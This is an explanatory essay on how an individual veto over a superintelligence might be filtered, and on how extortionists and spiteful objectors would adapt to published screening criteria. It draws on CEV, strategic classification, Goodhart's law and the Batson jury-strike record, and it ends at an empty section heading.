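# How malicious veto-holders adapt to published screening criteria

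## What is an individual veto over a superintelligence, and why would it need a filter?

An individual veto over a superintelligence is one person's power to block an action of the system, whatever everyone else wants. A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human at almost everything that takes thought, so it could rearrange the lives of people who never agreed to it. The veto would protect those people, but it would also let each of them block things that everybody else badly needs, and some would use it for money or out of spite. The proposal therefore includes a filter, which is the procedure and criteria that decide which vetoes count. No such system exists, and the arguments for and against it rely mostly on thought experiments.

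The veto belongs to a family of designs in which the machine defers to people instead of following a list of goals written by its builders. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues against such a list. It says that if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and that people today may be no wiser. A machine that defers can avoid making one generation's mistakes permanent. It still needs a rule for what deferring means, and literal obedience is a poor one, because people make requests based on false beliefs and billions of people ask for incompatible things.

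Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's attempt at such a rule. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. He would choose box B if he knew the facts, and Yudkowsky calls this choice his volition. CEV applies the same idea to everything people want. The superintelligence works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it acts where those wishes agree. The result can differ greatly from what a person currently wants. If Fred has decided to kill a man out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, then on Yudkowsky's account his extrapolated volition does not include the killing.

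This scheme weighs wishes by how strong and settled they are, so a strong, settled wish in 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one in 60%. Stopping something also takes less agreement than making something happen. The machine should, in Yudkowsky's words, "listen carefully for 'no.'" But this doesn't give individuals a veto, because one person's wish carries almost no weight among billions.

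### Why anyone wants a say that others cannot outvote

Thomas Cederborg, who analyses proposed goals for advanced AI, thinks this near-zero weight is the central defect of such schemes. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) starts with an AI that follows a voting rule under which any option that beats every other option head to head must win. If 51% of people agree about everything and mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible, the AI does it. Human electorates seldom face this because a majority that barely cares will not risk a civil war to persecute the other half of the country, but a superintelligence removes that risk.

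One repair is to make the majority bargain. In a version of CEV that borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as if a lottery among the votes would decide the outcome, though it does not. Even a small group then has something to trade. But *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows that this gives power to small groups who want to hurt everyone else. A few fanatics might want everyone else to suffer the worst punishment possible. Under the imaginary lottery, their votes carry a small chance of that outcome, and to avoid it the other delegates agree to vote for a lesser punishment. The lesser punishment can still be monstrous, because it only has to be far better than the worst thing a superintelligence could think up.

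Cederborg traces both failures to individuals' lack of meaningful influence over the preferences an AI adopts about them. In Cederborg's example, Steve is an ordinary man with no special influence over the project. The AI will adopt preferences about Steve, such as how he should live or whether he deserves to suffer. Because it derives them from billions of people, his influence on them is negligible. Because the AI is so capable, it will probably satisfy these preferences, so what happens to Steve depends mainly on what they are. Cederborg argues that Steve therefore has no reason to expect the AI to help rather than hurt him, and good reason to oppose its launch.

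The problem can arise without cruelty. In another of Cederborg's examples, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else would prefer him to be changed. They and Dave feel equally strongly, and nobody has any opinion about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will therefore change Dave.

Cederborg seems to move too quickly from "no influence" to "no reason to expect help". People have almost no influence over what strangers wish for them, yet most strangers wish them no harm. If extrapolation makes people kinder, as Yudkowsky hoped, Steve might do very well on goodwill alone. But he would have no protection if that goodwill failed, which is a serious problem when nobody can overrule the machine afterwards.

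The remedy in Cederborg's 2023 post is a rule about which preferences the AI may adopt. The AI ignores any preference about Steve unless it amounts to concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of its being taken into account. The same rule applies to preferences about everyone else. Cederborg regards this kind of influence as necessary for safety but far from sufficient. An individual veto is blunter because it applies to the AI's actions. Unless the designers limit it to matters about the veto-holder herself, it covers every action that affects her, including those that mainly concern other people.

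### What happens when everyone has one

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, with each person judging her own case. If a superintelligence may make only Pareto improvements, compared with a world that has no superintelligence, then everyone in effect has a veto over any action that would leave her worse off in her own judgment. Someone proposed this restriction as a patch for the parliament because it would stop the fanatics from threatening anybody. Cederborg objects that it would also block every other action.

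To show this, Cederborg introduced two characters, Gregg and Jeff, in an online exchange about the patch. Each believes that heretics must suffer and finds it intolerable for a powerful AI to exist and leave them unpunished. Neither would give up this demand for any amount of influence over the future. They disagree about who the heretics are, but every person alive is a heretic to at least one of them. At least one of them would therefore veto a cure for a disease, because it would improve the lives of people he wants to suffer. Punishing the heretics would be vetoed by the people to be punished. Every action is blocked, even if only two people in a population of billions are like Gregg and Jeff.

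The AI then does nothing, which may itself be a catastrophe. In one of Cederborg's variants, the AI never acts, and someone else eventually launches a badly designed one that kills everyone.

A commenter replied that preferences like these might not survive extrapolation. Heretics already go unpunished, the commenter argued, so it is odd to object to an AI merely because it would leave them unpunished. Heresy may mean nothing to a person who knows how the universe really works. Fanatics already trade with people they despise, so they might accept one more trade. Much of the moral difference between people also comes from what they happen to have learned and lived through, and extrapolation would tend to reduce those differences.

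Cederborg answered, first, that what happens to the average fanatic does not matter, because the deadlock stands if even one person still thinks the AI must punish Dave and Dave still refuses to be punished. Second, the fanatic's conviction is simpler than the commenter supposed. He feels directly that a being with the power to punish heretics is unethical if it does not, and that no unethical being should decide the fate of the world. This feeling does not rest on a factual premise that better information could correct. Plenty of people feel the same way about some outrage, even if few feel it about unpunished heresy. Cederborg argued that a method of extrapolation that removed the feeling would have rewritten the man's whole morality in a way he would find horrific.

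The commenter put the chance that such convictions would dissolve at only about one in five, and later agreed that no action would pass when compared with a world that has no superintelligence. Cederborg granted that people as extreme as Gregg and Jeff are rare. Cederborg still has the stronger argument here, because a rule that two holdouts can defeat requires extrapolation to soften practically everyone, and nobody has a working method of extrapolation to test whether it would.

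The holdouts don't have to be hateful, either. Cederborg also imagined Intef and Ahmose, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once pulled down an older temple and used its stones for a newer one, which later fell too. Intef thinks that anyone with the power to do so must rebuild the older temple from those stones. Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Each considers an AI that fails to do this unfit to be in charge. Hardly anyone else would mind either project, but together the two demands block every action. A perfect filter for malicious vetoes would therefore still leave honest people deadlocked, so it can be only part of a workable design.

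Ordinary policymaking avoids this problem by not counting certain people. In Cederborg's example, an economist calls a reform a Pareto improvement even though some citizens want heretics to burn in hell and will object to anything that makes heretics' lives better. The economist excludes these citizens without ever deciding to, because economists assume they can ignore such people, and in a debate about taxes they can. That assumption is an unspoken filter, and someone has to write it down once each of those citizens holds a real veto.

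### Three kinds of veto-holder

A sincere objector vetoes an action because it would harm her or violate something she values, not to win a concession or hurt anybody. For example, a woman might refuse to sell the end of her garden for an access road because lorries would pass her kitchen window all day. She may have no price, but if she does, it is whatever would make up for the lorries.

An extortionist has little or no objection to an action but vetoes it in order to be paid to withdraw the veto. A similar tactic is familiar in property development. RICS, the professional body for surveyors, describes a neighbour who learns that a developer needs her piece of land to go ahead, and asks for far more than it is worth. Surveyors call such land a ransom strip. No statute fixes the price, so the two sides may settle on any sum, but valuers often start from a 1961 case, *Stokes v Cambridge Corporation*,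 in which the judge set the price at a third of the increase in value that the strip brought to the development land. The neighbour is breaking no law, so "extortionist" here describes her motive.

Yudkowsky uses the word "spoilant" for someone who truly prefers that other people fare badly. Spite is the everyday form of this preference. Oakland University's *Research explores spitefulness, an understudied 'dark' personality trait* (2014) reproduces statements from a questionnaire that measures spitefulness. In one, a person whose neighbour complains about loud music turns it up just to irritate the neighbour, even at the risk of a fine. The psychologist David Marcus cites a definition from behavioural economics, in which a spiteful person will accept a loss to make someone else worse off.

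Malicious veto-holders are either extortionists or spoilants, and a test of sincerity can catch extortionists but not spoilants. Suppose the filter could reliably tell whether someone would still object if she had nothing to gain by objecting. The woman with the kitchen window would still object, so she passes. The owner of the ransom strip would not, so the test catches her, unless she has altered her own mind to make the threat genuine. The spoilant passes because she would still object, with complete conviction. Gregg and Jeff also pass, because they honestly believe they are doing their duty.

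So a test of sincerity can at best remove extortionists. Excluding a spoilant requires judging what she wants, and somebody has to make the moral decision about which genuine wishes deserve a veto. Better lie detection can't settle that. A person can also be both an extortionist and a sincere objector, since she may really dislike the road and still ask for three times what would compensate her for it.

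How much could spoilants do? Yudkowsky gave some figures in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, after Cederborg had pointed out the flaw in the parliament. Suppose 1% of people would really prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and suppose Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, measured against nothing at all. Score nothing as 0, Heaven as +1 and Hell as −100. The delegates bargain from a baseline in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. If every other dictator would create Heaven for all, an ordinary person faces a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100:

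0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

For the other 99%, the gamble is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the spoilants every resource in return for a promise not to create Hell. As Yudkowsky puts it, the spoilants "can steal the entire future".

The calculation uses a random-dictator bargaining baseline, so its numbers do not apply to a veto. Under a universal veto, nobody can threaten Hell, because the victims would block it. The most a spoilant can do is keep the superintelligence from acting, which leaves people with whatever they would have had without it. That threat is smaller, provided that a world with an idle superintelligence is tolerable, but a single spoilant can carry it out. In the dictator lottery with these scores, by contrast, spoilants have to make up about 1% of the population before the gamble turns bad.

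Some evidence suggests that such people exist outside thought experiments. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed that if hell did not exist we should create it to punish evil people, chose "forever" as the length of punishment, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. The essay also warns that fanatics may still endorse their values after idealised reflection, which is also Cederborg's point about extrapolation.

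These percentages need heavy discounting, because agreeing with a survey statement about hell has no consequences, and wanting evil people to suffer is different from wanting everyone else to suffer. But when every individual has a veto, even a tiny share of malicious people matters. A thousandth of the lowest percentage, applied to the world's population, is still hundreds of thousands of people.

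### What a filter can examine

A filter can use five kinds of evidence, which differ in how easily a person can supply what the filter requires.

- Her stated reasons. The owner of the ransom strip can say that she loves her garden, whether or not she does.
- Her conduct. Did she object before or after she learned what the project was worth? Has she named a price, and does the objection vanish when somebody meets it?
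- Her past record, meaning the other vetoes she has cast and how many of them she dropped for payment.
- The effects of the veto: who loses by it, how much, and whether it spares the veto-holder anything. This is one way to reach a spoilant without reading her mind, since her veto costs others a great deal and protects her from nothing. It can also wrong a sincere objector whose loss is real but invisible to outsiders, as a religious injury often is.
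- Her state of mind: what she wants and why, as a superintelligence might read it from a model of her.

Yudkowsky's proposals contain an early filter on states of mind. CEV, as Arbital describes it, has a fallback in case humanity's extrapolated wishes are appalling. The machine first extrapolates everyone's wishes, then uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to decide yes or no on the result. If the answer is no, it extrapolates humanity's wishes again, leaving out every decision process that, given unchecked power, would not bother to consult other people's wishes or care about their welfare. The machine then checks the new result against the contributors' extrapolated wishes, and shuts down if the answer is no again.

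This filter screens people by what they would do to others if nobody could stop them, rather than by their sincerity, so it would remove the spoilant who passes a sincerity test. It would also remove people who wish nobody harm but are indifferent to strangers. The page's reply to anyone who complains of being left out is that if acting unilaterally is acceptable, then so is unilaterally removing the people who would do it.

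## How does a published filter teach extortionists what to say and do?

An extortionist who can read the filter's criteria can treat them as instructions. Suppose the superintelligence proposes an access road across the ransom strip owner's land. Suppose also that a veto counts if the objector describes a harm to herself, objected before she knew what the project was worth, has named no price, and has never dropped a veto for money. If this is her first veto, she can easily meet most of these criteria. She writes that lorries would ruin her garden, doesn't mention money, and waits for the people who want the road to make an offer. The timing rule might catch her this time, but next time she will object to every project on the first day, in case one turns out to be valuable. Once she has taken a payment, she will no longer meet the last criterion, so she will want to hide the payment or put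 her cousin's name on the next veto.

### Passing as a purchase

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave a name and a basic model to the study of decision rules applied to people who change their observable features to pass. In the paper's opening example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools admitted children on that basis, parents could buy an attic full of unread books.

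The model is a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule f, which gives every possible set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A second player, Contestant, starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's best response is the y that makes this as large as possible:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 by going from reject to accept. It therefore finds the lowest-cost features that the rule accepts, and changes to them if the cost is less than 2. If the cost is more than 2, or if the rule already accepts its original features, Contestant changes nothing. Jury does well when the verdict on the changed features matches the truth about the original ones.

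Suppose the strip's owner expects £20,000 for withdrawing her veto, and a convincing file of photographs, letters and a surveyor's report would cost her £3,000. She buys the file. Her profit is the same whether or not she minds the road, unless lying makes the file more expensive. A spoilant isn't after a payment, so no payment limits what she will spend. Criteria expensive enough to deter an extortionist may therefore not deter a spoilant.

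### Copying the honest pattern

Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to fake, and language models have made faking them easier. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models, one standard deviation of extra tailoring to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as taking $26 off a bid, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. Once language models could do the tailoring, it stopped predicting who would finish.

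In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a button that writes proposals for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, tracked more than five million proposals and found that the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and also affected proposals that people wrote without the button, presumably because employers could not tell the difference. Similarly, a letter that a sincere objector writes herself loses its value as evidence once anyone can produce one like it.

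Economists call it pooling when honest and dishonest people send the same message, which then carries no information. On Freelancer.com, the correlation with replies fell about halfway to zero, and the correlation with job offers fell below zero. Employers relied more on work histories instead, which Cui and colleagues warn may favour established workers over newcomers. A filter that relied on people's past vetoes would have the same problem with first-time objectors.

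Colombia is a closer match than that site, where the workers were not lying and nobody had published a rule for them to copy. From 1994 its municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a poverty score from 0 to 100, and urban families at 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. At first many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians held more interviews around elections. Sometime after July 1997 municipal officials learned how the scoring worked. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, show that a sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47. Household surveys that carried no benefits showed no such break.

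Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where suspiciously many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of those families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had mostly supplied answers that would produce the score they wanted instead of changing the score itself. Many of the cheats were probably officials looking for votes rather than the families themselves, so the person who adapts to a filter may not be the person it screens.

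This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a regularity found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide such collapses into four variants:

- Regressional: the measure is imperfect, so choosing the highest scorers also selects for its errors.
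- Extremal: selection pushes the measure into an unusual range, where its old link with the goal fails.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different goals, breaks it.

In a simple model of the extortionist's adversarial behaviour, the regulator uses a score M = G + X, where G is what the regulator cares about and X is everything else that raises the score. The extortionist sees which score the regulator has chosen and then works to increase X. For a veto over a road, G might be how badly the road would hurt the objector, and X might be how well she has documented that harm.

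### Rulings, coaches and newcomers

Published criteria leave some words vague, so it may be unclear whether a spoiled view counts as harm, or whether a hint about compensation counts as naming a price. Each ruling settles another question like these, and extortionists can read the rulings too. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn a rule from its outcomes even when nobody publishes it. The first extortionist has to find a passing form of words by trial and error, but later ones can copy it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models this sort of feedback, treating today's criteria as affecting how hard it will be for later applicants to game them.

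People who learn what passes a filter soon trade that knowledge. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report that a quick search found more than 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score."

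Coaching works better when it covers the test as well as the condition. Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, asked 90 healthy people to fake a brain injury. Some got no advice, some learned the usual symptoms, and some also got tips on avoiding detection, such as not doing too badly. One test had 100 picture questions that people with real brain injuries find easy. Real patients averaged 97.8 correct answers. Fakers without advice averaged 88.1, those who knew only the symptoms 85.1, and those who also had the tips 93.7. Knowing the symptoms didn't help on this test, but adding the tips closed much of the gap with real patients. Publishing a filter's criteria gives everyone this knowledge of how fakes are detected. Some lawyers would pass it on anyway, since 48% of American lawyers in a survey the paper cites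 thought they should tell clients about psychological tests.

People do not adapt perfectly, though. Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that tracked how they used their phones. The app offered them up to 1,000 shillings, roughly ten dollars, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. When the researchers disclosed how the rule worked, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average, a serious loss, but the models still worked. Some behaviour was also harder to fake. Participants could easily send extra texts, but getting other people to contact them was harder. Ten dollars is a weak incentive, however, and someone trying to extort a superintelligence might hope for far more.

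Finally, new people join in. Manheim and Garrabrant call an incentive that backfires like this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill, and India ended up with more of them. Similarly, a landowner who had never thought about the road may discover that objecting to it pays. Suppose the file still costs £3,000 and the payment is still £20,000. If one extortionate veto in ten gets through, the file brings in £2,000 on average and isn't worth buying, but if nine in ten get through, it brings in £18,000.

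Some evidence suggests that paying extortionists leads to more extortion. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. Researchers disagree about how well a refusal to pay deters kidnappers, and kidnapping is very different from objecting to a road. But a kidnapper risks prison or death, whereas under this proposal anyone may cast a veto by filing some paperwork, so extortion should, if anything, be easier to take up.

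### What adaptation does to the numbers

In a hypothetical example that combines these steps, 950 of 1,000 vetoes are sincere and 50 are malicious. At first the filter passes 90% of the sincere vetoes and 10% of the malicious ones. Then the malicious veto-holders learn to pass 90% of the time, and their success attracts others, so malicious vetoes rise from 50 to 200. Finally, the authorities tighten the criteria, which cuts the sincere pass rate to 60% but leaves the coached extortionists' rate at 90%.

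| Stage | Sincere vetoes that pass | Malicious vetoes that pass | Malicious share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 855 of 950 | 5 of 50 | 0.6% |
| After adaptation | 855 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 5% |
| After new entry | 855 of 950 | 180 of 200 | 17% |
| After stricter criteria | 570 of 950 | 180 of 200 | 24% |

After adaptation, 5% of the vetoes that pass are malicious, the same as the malicious share of all vetoes cast. The filter still turns people away, but it no longer separates the two groups. In the last row, the strict filter is worse than no filter. Without a filter, 200 of 1,150 vetoes would be malicious, or 17%. The strict filter stops 20 malicious vetoes and 380 sincere ones, so a veto that passes is more likely to be malicious than one picked at random from all those cast.

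El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw a distinction that fits these rows fairly well. Pushing harder on the measure doesn't help the real goal under a weak Goodhart's law, and harms it under a strong one. They prove that which one applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

The 90% pass rate assumed for coached extortionists is pessimistic, given how imperfectly people adapted in Kenya. But a lower rate would not make the filter adequate. If only half of the 200 malicious vetoes passed, they would still make up about 10% of everything that passed under the original criteria.

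### One pass is enough

These percentages make the problem look milder than it is. A bank that approves a few bad loans loses some money and carries on. A single veto that passes blocks the whole action, however many others the filter caught. If each of n malicious vetoes on one action has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1,000 people maliciously veto a cure for a disease, and each has only a 0.1% chance of passing the filter. The chance that at least one gets through is 63%. At the 10% pass rate from before adaptation, if 50 people maliciously veto the same action, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one gets through and blocks it.

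If one in a million of the world's roughly eight billion people maliciously vetoes a given action, there will be about 8,000 malicious vetoes. To keep the chance of a wrongful block under 1%, a filter can pass only about one in 800,000 of them. Actual tests for faking miss far more than that. The picture test that Rüsseler and colleagues studied missed 12% to 33% of fakers, at a setting where it also wrongly flagged 27% of real patients.

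It is convenient to assume that vetoes pass or fail independently, but this is probably wrong here, because coached vetoes share a script and tend to pass or fail together. This lowers the chance that at least one of them passes on the first attempt. But a coach whose script fails can write another and try again with little effort.

### What honest objectors pay, and what they gain

The usual answer to gaming is to raise the bar, and sincere people have to clear it too. Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a rule as the average cost, among people who deserve to pass, of the cheapest change that would get them accepted. In symbols, where y = 1 marks a deserving person and x′ is her features after the change:

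burden = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ that the rule accepts | y = 1 ]

Milli and colleagues consider an institution that accepts everyone whose features suggest at least a certain probability of deserving acceptance. If nobody games the rule, the most accurate cut-off is 50%. Once people start gaming it, those slightly below the cut-off change their features to pass, so the institution raises the cut-off until fewer undeserving people can reach it. Deserving people between the old cut-off and the new one must then change their features too. Milli and colleagues prove that any cut-off more accurate than the original 50% one also imposes a larger burden on deserving people, and the most accurate one imposes the largest burden of all the cut-offs worth considering.

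The burden also falls unevenly. If adapting takes one group κ times as much effort or money as another, and the two are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the burden on the group that adapts more easily, so it widens as the threshold rises. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore puts more of the extra burden on Black borrowers. A stricter filter for vetoes would likewise put more of the extra burden on people who write badly, write in a second language or can't afford a surveyor. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that when people adapt, fixed thresholds inherently violate individual fairness, the requirement that similar people be treated similarly.

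The model of Milli and colleagues may be too optimistic for vetoes. They assume that people who look less deserving need more effort to reach the bar, which is why raising it improves accuracy for a while. A professional extortionist with a coach and a tested script might need less effort than an upset villager who has never written to an official. Stricter criteria would then shut out the villager and let the extortionist through, as in the last row of the table.

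Suspicion alone does similar harm. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes a study in which six actors pretended to have post-traumatic stress disorder at a treatment facility. The clinicians noticed nothing at first. After being warned that some of their patients were faking, they misjudged 57% of the genuine patients and correctly identified only 50% of the actors, though six actors is a tiny sample.

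Still, sincere objectors can read published criteria too. Without them, the woman with the kitchen window might send three pages on the history of the lane and forget to mention the lorries. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) describes people who know something about a decision process as using both honest and dishonest means to get a good result. Some of the honest means change the underlying facts. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, gives the example of a borrower who pays off old debts to raise her credit score and becomes a safer borrower as a result. Requiring objectors to say what would remove the harm could have a similar effect if it led the woman to realise that a tall hedge would be enough.

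Hiding the rule would take this help away from honest objectors. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) that a hidden rule can reject qualified people who would have passed under a published one. In the illustrative count, if clear criteria raised the sincere pass rate from 90% to 99%, about 85 more honest objectors would keep their vetoes, while the malicious share after adaptation would fall only from 5% to 4.6%.

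## What happened when real institutions screened objections by their stated reasons?

Courts and planning authorities have screened objections by their stated reasons for decades, and in both places people learned which reasons pass. The closest equivalent to an individual veto is the peremptory challenge, which lets a lawyer in an American trial remove a prospective juror without giving a reason, no matter how many other people would accept that juror. Each side gets a fixed number of these strikes. In 2002, Missouri allowed each side nine in death penalty cases.

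Some lawyers used their strikes to keep Black people off juries. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965) the US Supreme Court held this unconstitutional, but required defendants to prove it by showing a pattern across many cases. According to *Selection of the Trial Jury* (2014), a UNC School of Government manual for North Carolina defence lawyers, nobody met that standard in the federal courts for twenty years.

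In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the Supreme Court replaced the *Swain* standard with a test that a judge can apply within a single trial. It has three steps:

1. The lawyer who objects to a strike points to something suspicious. For example, a prosecutor might have struck two of the eight white people available and both of the Black people.
2. The lawyer who made the strike gives a reason that has nothing to do with race.
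3. The judge decides whether the strike was deliberate discrimination and the reason a cover for it.

The second step is very easy to pass. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995) the Supreme Court ruled that the reason doesn't have to be plausible, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the judge believes it at step three. Justice Thurgood Marshall had agreed with the result in *Batson* but warned that any prosecutor could easily assert a neutral reason and that trial judges were badly placed to second-guess it. He wanted to abolish peremptory challenges altogether.

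A judge reviewing a prosecutor's strikes of Black jurors has much the same task as someone screening vetoes, because the motive is hidden and everybody knows which reasons the rule accepts. But the prosecutor usually wants the strike itself, because he thinks it will help him win, whereas an extortionist wants to be paid to withdraw her veto.

### A ready supply of neutral reasons

By 1995 prosecutors in North Carolina had a sheet of ready-made reasons for striking jurors, titled "Batson Justifications: Articulating Juror Negatives", which the state's Conference of District Attorneys handed out at training sessions. The North Carolina Supreme Court called it a "cheat sheet" in a 2022 opinion (quoted in Autry and Morgan 2025, a course for defence lawyers). The UNC School of Government gives crossed arms as an example of the reasons on such sheets. A trial judge who reviewed the training materials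 found that they were meant to help prosecutors avoid being found in violation of *Batson*, not to help them avoid discriminating. The sheet coached prosecutors on how to pass the test, much as tips helped healthy volunteers fake a brain injury.

In *People v. Randall* (1996), an Illinois appeal court wrote of "the charade that has become the Batson process" and joked that every new prosecutor must receive a book of time-tested explanations for striking jurors. The judges listed possible entries, each taken from a real case. Lawyers had said that they struck people for being too old or too young, for being single or divorced, for renting a home, for keeping a hat on and for misspelling the name of an employer. New Jersey Courts' *Batson Questioned; Peremptories Challenged*, a collection of criticisms by judges and researchers, reproduces the passage.

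One person on the list had tried to make eye contact with the defendant. In a different case, a federal appeal court accepted that a lawyer had honestly struck Black jurors for a lack of eye contact. When courts accept so many reasons, a lawyer can choose whom to strike and then find a reason that fits almost anyone.

In *State v. Tucker* (2023), the North Carolina Supreme Court held that merely possessing a crib sheet from an approved training course does not raise an inference that a prosecutor struck a juror because of race. The logic is frustrating but hard to fault. If fair and biased prosecutors attend the same courses, you can't tell from the handout which kind a prosecutor is. Everyone would have access to a published filter's criteria too, so nobody could treat an objector's knowledge of them as a sign of bad faith.

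### When the court publishes the list itself

New York's appeal courts tried to make the judge's job easier by writing guidelines on which common reasons to presume honest and which to presume pretexts. Judge Constance Baker Motley criticised these guidelines in *Minetos v. City University of New York* (1996), a case in which both sides had broken the rule.

The plaintiff had sued her employer, a university, for discrimination and wanted a new trial, partly because the university's lawyers had struck only Black and Hispanic prospective jurors. The lawyers said that one was a schoolteacher like the plaintiff and that another had never worked in an office. Judge Motley didn't believe them. She also didn't believe the plaintiff's side, which had struck only white men and said it did so because they were pro-management. She denied the new trial and banned peremptory challenges from her courtroom.

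Motley wrote that the guidelines had unfortunately created "a how-to guide for defeating Batson challenges". Lawyers could learn from them which reasons would survive review, but nothing in them ensured that the reasons lawyers gave were true. But Motley also found that federal rulings made without such a list were "all over the map". For instance, one appeals court accepted a lack of education as an honest reason for striking Black jurors, while another treated it as a pretext.

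### How much the filter caught

The North Carolina Supreme Court remarked in 2020 that it had never once ruled that the state intentionally discriminated against a juror of colour in violation of *Batson*. By then the test was 34 years old. Autry and Morgan compare how often prosecutors in the state's largest cities removed Black and white jurors:

| City | Black removal rate divided by white removal rate |
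|---|---|
| Winston-Salem | 3.0 |
| Durham | 2.6 |
| Charlotte | 2.5 |
| Raleigh | 1.7 |
| Greensboro | 1.7 |
| Fayetteville | 1.7 |

Researchers who studied the trials of people on the state's death row in 2010 found a similar gap. In those trials, prosecutors struck eligible Black jurors at about 2.5 times the rate of other eligible jurors. In Houston County, Alabama, prosecutors struck 80% of the qualified Black jurors in cases that ended in a death sentence between 2005 and 2009.

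These ratios don't show how many strikes were racist. If Black jurors in a city are more likely to have had bad experiences with the police, a prosecutor who strikes everyone with such an experience will remove more of them without considering race. The ratios also don't show that *Batson* achieved nothing, because they might have been higher without it. But it would be strange if none of the strikes that North Carolina's highest court reviewed in 34 years were deliberately discriminatory, so *Batson* probably missed most of the deliberate discrimination it was meant to catch.

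When proof of a false reason did turn up, it came from outside the screening process. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled for Timothy Foster, a Black man whom a Georgia jury had sentenced to death in 1987. Prosecutors had struck every Black person left in the jury pool and given a series of race-neutral reasons, which the Georgia courts accepted. Years later, Foster's lawyers obtained the prosecution's notes through a public records request. Someone had highlighted the Black prospective jurors' names in green and written a "B" beside them, and the same people headed a list of "definite NO's". Prosecutors who read about the case can avoid similar exposure by not keeping such notes.

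### Reasons that the speaker believes

Marshall suspected that many of the lawyers who adapted were not lying. He wrote in *Batson* that a prosecutor's own racism, conscious or not, might lead him to see a Black juror as "sullen" but not a white juror who behaved identically. The judge might share the bias and find the explanation convincing.

In an experiment published in 2007, the psychologists Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to play the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant and strike one of two prospective jurors. Each juror's profile contained something that might worry a prosecutor, and the experimenters varied which of the two men was Black. Participants were more likely to strike a man when he was Black, but they rarely mentioned race when they explained the choice. They usually cited whatever in his profile could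 count against him. The UNC School of Government quotes the study's conclusion that such explanations "are unlikely to be useful for identifying" the influence of race.

An imaginary trial puts less pressure on people than a real one, and the experiment can't distinguish people who hid their motive from those who didn't know it. In both cases, a judge could have learned almost nothing about the motive from the stated reason. Washington's Supreme Court has also said that people act on unconscious bias far more often when a respectable reason is available. If so, a list of acceptable reasons might encourage biased strikes as well as disguise them.

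Something similar could happen to a veto-holder. The owner of the ransom strip may start out wanting money, spend a month writing about lorries and her garden, and end up believing that her garden was her reason all along. She would then pass any test for lying.

### Comparing what people say with what they do

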